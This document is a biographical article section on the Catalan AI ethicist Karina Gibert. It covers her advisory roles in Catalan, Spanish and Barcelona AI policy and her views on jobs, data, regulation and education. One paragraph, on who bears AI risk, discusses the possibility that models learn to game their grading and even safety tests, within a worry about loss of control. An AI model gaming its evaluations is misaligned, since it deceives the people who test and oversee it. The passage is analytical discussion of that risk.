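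FIB held its own tribute on 5 May 2026 and describes it in *Tribute event to Professor Karina Gibert for the Medal of Honor* (2026). The school's dean, Anna Rio, chaired the event, and UPC's rector, Francesc Torres, opened it. Núria Castell, a former dean of FIB and a fellow member of donesCOEINF, gave the main speech about Gibert's career. Six people who knew her through her work then took part in a round table, among them Javier Vázquez-Salceda, who had been on the winning HackingBullipedia team. Rull spoke about her scientific and social contributions, and the Catalan interior minister, Núria Parlon, also attended. Gibert received a bouquet and expressed her gratitude in a speech.

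## Her route to AI ethics and her public positions

The Parliament's medal honoured public work on AI that Gibert had begun about seven years earlier. When she began, she already had some experience as an adviser on health. In her CV at UIB, she lists advising the Catalan health department on the long-term care law (2005 to 2008) and the World Health Organization on mental health systems in low- and middle-income countries (2008 to 2010). In February 2017 she taught an introduction to cybersecurity and data protection for mobile health systems. Medical data raise questions of consent and privacy with or without AI, so she was probably already familiar with some of the issues in AI ethics.

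### Catalonia.AI and its four instruments

In October 2018 Gibert joined the working group for Catalonia.AI, the Catalan government's AI strategy. The group came under the general secretariat for telecommunications, cybersecurity and digital society. Her CV also lists a cross-sector group on AI in Catalonia, dated April 2018, which may have been an earlier stage of the same work.

On her university page, Gibert calls herself a co-writer of the strategy, and her contributor biography in the magazine *Idees* uses similar wording. Neither indicates which parts she wrote. The interviewer for Barcelona City Council credited her with active participation, which is the safer description.

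The government meant to launch the strategy at the end of 2019, but elections delayed it until February 2020, just before the pandemic. (On her university page, Gibert gives 28 February 2018, which must be a slip, since she had not yet joined the working group.) It has four instruments:

| Purpose | Instrument | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | AIRA | the alliance of five research centres that includes IDEAI |
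| Innovation | CIDAI | a centre that runs applied projects and helps companies try AI |
| Adoption | DCA-IA | the AI community of the Digital Catalonia Alliance, a network of technology companies |
| Ethics | OEIAC | the Catalan observatory for AI ethics, at the University of Girona |

Gibert thinks CIDAI is perhaps the most active of the four. Its projects have used AI to study how antibiotics affect the quality and quantity of meat from farm animals, to regulate traffic, and to redistribute bicycles in Barcelona's bike-sharing service. It also advises small companies and start-ups. The strategy subsidises a first trial, so a firm can find out whether AI is useful to it without paying upfront.

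She says she joined OEIAC's advisory committee in December 2020 and CIDAI's ethics committee in May 2021. While she was director of IDEAI, it joined AIRA. She is therefore partly judging her own work when she calls the strategy's ethical approach "impeccable".

CiutadanIA, a free online public course, also came out of Catalonia.AI. Gibert has led the project since May 2022. Three years later, her team was updating the course and often used its material as the basis for training in companies.

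### Public talks and the European Commission

Gibert began speaking publicly about AI ethics while the working group was still preparing the strategy. On 20 June 2019 she was invited to speak at a Barcelona workshop on ethics and AI that a Catalan government programme helped to organise. She spoke on the subject again that October at SheLeader, a networking event. In March 2020 she lectured on the industrial, ethical and gender challenges of AI, and three months later she became her professional college's vice-dean for equality and ethics.

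She says she also advised the European Commission on AI ethics in this period, from September 2019 to April 2020, but she does not name the group she advised or the subject of any advice. The Commission published its ethics guidelines before then, in April 2019, and proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, afterwards, in April 2021, so her dates give no reason to credit her with either text. Barcelona City Council's introduction to her interview also lists the Commonwealth among the bodies she has advised, but she does not mention it in her CV or on her university page.

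### Advice in Catalonia and Spain

Gibert gives the year she joined the Catalan government's data ethics committee as 2021 on her university page and 2022 in her CV. *Com ho fa l'Administració per governar les dades en temps d'IA?* (Canals, 2024), a post on a provincial government website, introduces her as a member, which confirms that she belonged to the committee in February 2024. The committee's name suggests that it deals with how the government uses data, but none of these sources describes its work or her part in it.

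Her CV also lists work since February 2021 as an AI expert for a *ponencia de estudio* of the Spanish Senate, a group of senators who study a subject and write a report, in this case on the regulation of new technologies. More than 30 speakers had discussed subjects such as cybersecurity, digital rights, AI and the metaverse by the time the Senate debated the report in October 2022, according to GPP Senado's *Esther del Brío pone en valor el estudio de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2022), a press note from the conservative People's Party group. Gibert may have been one of them, but her CV is not enough to attribute any recommendation to her.

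Her work on Spain's AI sandbox is closer to regulation. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where companies try out new products with the authorities' help. Spain's version let them work out how to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before selling their products. Gibert lists herself as a 2023 member of the advisory board for the sandbox guides at SEDIA, Spain's state secretariat for digitalisation and AI. In her CV, she lists advice on "digital transformation law" from 2022, which may be the same appointment.

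Gibert's date of 2023 is plausible, even though companies entered the sandbox only in April 2025. Arellano Toledo's *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo* mentions in passing that work on the guides was already under way in 2023.

The sandbox began with twelve systems, in areas such as biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure and medical diagnosis. The companies checked their systems against the Act's requirements and adapted the systems to meet them, with training from the ministry and advice from experts SEDIA had appointed. The results went into two introductory guides and thirteen technical ones, on subjects such as risk management, data governance and transparency, according to *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). The guides are not binding. At the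 closing event in June 2026, the ministry gave diplomas to the eleven systems that had finished and to the experts who had helped them (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

The *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA* from AESIA, Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, credits the expert advisory group as a whole. The ministry's 2025 announcement names all the companies but none of the experts. The evidence that Gibert was one of the advisers is therefore her own account, and it is unclear which guides she worked on.

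On 23 March 2023 Barcelona's mayor, Ada Colau, appointed Gibert to the city's new advisory council on AI, ethics and digital rights. This is her best-documented advisory post, though she leaves it out of her CV and university page. Gaseta Municipal's *Decret d'Alcaldia S1/D/2023-180 de 23 de març* (2023) lists her among fifteen expert members, along with Cecilio Angulo and Ulises Cortés.

### Who is responsible for the risks

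Gibert holds that the risks of AI lie with the people who create, manage and use it, and are not inherent in the technology. She said so to Barcelona City Council in 2025, after giving three examples: people who use ChatGPT for fun despite the resources it consumes, organisations that adopt AI overnight without preparing for it, and the release of tools that violate fundamental rights without oversight.

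She gives the same explanation for biased systems in her 2024 essay for the yearbook of CIDOB, an international affairs research centre in Barcelona. She attributes bias to bad practice across the industry. Developers train a system on the first data they can get, without designing a proper sample, and then invest too little in testing. Her position is convincing on this point, because developers can collect better data and test for longer.

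It is less convincing for failures that developers neither choose nor notice. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover, in which people lose control of AI systems. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they can learn to game the grading. Even a careful, well-meaning company could produce such a model. Gibert's texts support a reply: people design the grading and decide how much testing a system needs before release and how much it may do on its own. In the CIDOB essay, she asks for tests to ensure that systems stay robust in unexpected situations, and she prefers intelligent assistants to fully autonomous systems. This is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but it leaves much of the technical problem unsolved, since a model that has learned to game its grading might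 also game the tests.

Gibert does not discuss losing control of AI in this sense in the essay or in her 2025 interviews. She comes closest when she writes that the first principle of European AI ethics is for AI to have no agency. That is a strict reading, because the first requirement in the Commission's guidelines is *human* agency and oversight, which limits autonomous systems without ruling them out. Her keynote at a business technology conference in Málaga in June 2026 had "without losing control" in its title, but according to DES's *Responsible AI at scale* (2026), it was about how companies keep control of the AI they use as they expand it. She has also complained about "catastrophic messages" in the media, but she was answering a question mainly about jobs. It is unclear from these statements whether she thinks a loss of control is likely.

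*Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (Terrasa, 2023), an *El Mundo* report with a copy on UPC's website, also doesn't give Gibert's view of the proposed six-month pause, and doesn't mention her. It covers the open letter in which nearly 3,000 people, including Elon Musk, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It quotes Cortés, her doctoral supervisor, who compared the situation to leaving a thousand uncertified cars in Madrid for anyone to drive without a licence. Cortés signed the letter, but that doesn't show whether Gibert agreed with it.

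### Jobs

Gibert also holds people, specifically employers, responsible for what happens to jobs. She told Barcelona City Council that the future of the labour market depends on business strategy and staff management, not on AI. When AI saves time, a company can lay people off and leave the others as stressed as before, or it can keep everyone and let them do the work better. She prefers to keep everyone, partly because she believes every sector has too few staff.

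She compares AI to the washing machine, which took over the heaviest part of a job that used to take women hours. She suggests that a doctor with less digital paperwork could spend more time with patients, and that a production-line worker could supervise the alerts from a machine that detects faults better than a person does. In the CIDOB essay, she adds that earlier upheavals created new kinds of work, and she wants support and retraining for the least prepared workers.

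Employers decide whether to cut staff, but technology changes what each option costs. A company whose competitors have used AI to cut staff may struggle to keep everyone, even if its managers agree with Gibert. The pressure could be considerable. Terrasa cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate about 300 million jobs. Gibert gives no figures for her claim that all sectors are short of staff, and companies in sectors without a shortage have less reason to do as she suggests. She asks companies to adopt better policies but does not propose a law requiring them to.

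She is more cautious about the distant future. When the council's interviewer asked about Bill Gates's suggestion of a two- or three-day working week, she replied that she had no crystal ball.

### Data, energy and water

Gibert argues in the CIDOB essay that useful AI does not always need massive data, which are sometimes impossible to get. Clinical trials, for example, involve as few patients as possible for ethical reasons. She also asks why a smartwatch should record its owner's temperature every five seconds. That makes more than 17,000 readings a day, nearly all of them normal, and storing them takes computing time, space and energy. She expects that governments will soon need "data economy" policies to encourage ways of leaving out uninformative data without making the rest less useful.

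This fits her research, much of which concerns fields where specialists' knowledge has to make up for limited data. The argument is strongest for systems with a single, well-defined purpose. It does not show that a general chatbot, which learns from an enormous amount of text, could work with much less.

In an interview with Barcelona City Council, Gibert said that a tool like ChatGPT uses so much energy and water that it should not be available for everyone to play with. She gave no figures and did not explain who would decide which uses are worthwhile. Earlier in the interview, she had welcomed people being able to talk to generative AI in ordinary language, because this should keep those without technical skills from being left behind. The two views are hard to combine in practice, since an open chatbot serves both those people and people who are only playing.

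### Regulation, privacy and democracy

Gibert supports European regulation and is frank about its drawbacks. In the CIDOB essay, she writes that ethical and legal requirements make AI more expensive to develop and slower to reach the market, and that small companies suffer most. She adds that systems that learn only from data people have agreed to share will probably be less accurate. She wants new ways to reduce these problems but does not specify any. The sandbox guides, which come with checklists and suit companies of different sizes, are one practical attempt to do so.

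Gibert proposes a certificate that would list the data a system was trained on, like the ingredients label on processed food, so that buyers could judge whether the data represent the people the system will be used on. Buyers could use it to spot a poor sample but not to tell whether the system works, so her call for more testing also matters.

She warns that combining two sets of data, such as health and housing records, can reveal protected identities. She also notes that Spanish law has recognised the right to be forgotten since 2018 but that people can still rarely exercise it.

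A later article, Gibert (2025), in *Intel·ligència Artificial Impacte Social i riscos democràtics*, is about democracy. Its bibliography includes work on deepfakes, filter bubbles and Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used psychological profiles to target voters. It also lists a report on AI in Catalan public administration that she wrote with two colleagues. The Catalan government published the report in 2023, and it is a more tangible contribution than most of the committee posts in her CV.

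In her 2024 essay, Gibert writes that people are afraid of practices such as China's social credit system and the legal trade in psychological profiles in the United States, where a life insurer might buy one. She thinks Catalonia's administration is committed to using AI to manage social services and benefits better, but that it must first get people to see it more as a guarantor of their welfare and less as an inspector.

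### Public education

Gibert has argued for public education about AI since at least 2020. In *Intel·ligència Artificial, mite o realitat?*, Gibert (2020) holds that people need to understand what AI is, how it developed and how it works to face the challenges it brings. She still held this view in 2025, when she complained that many people take ChatGPT for the whole of AI.

She advises parents to learn enough about generative AI to recognise when their children are misusing it. She told Calsina that prohibitions had never led to good results in her experience, and that schools cannot keep students away from the technology anyway. In her view, a child who gets the solution to a maths problem from ChatGPT should study why it works, then solve the problem again without looking. For written work, students should check the AI's statements against other sources. Schools would then have them present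 the work and defend what they included or left out, which would show whether they have studied the subject.

Calsina also asked whether people might lose control of education to AI. In reply, Gibert described tools that would accompany each student and adapt lessons to their pace, which could help both those who are bored and those who now need paid extra classes. She thinks it matters most that children want to learn, not merely to pass an exam.
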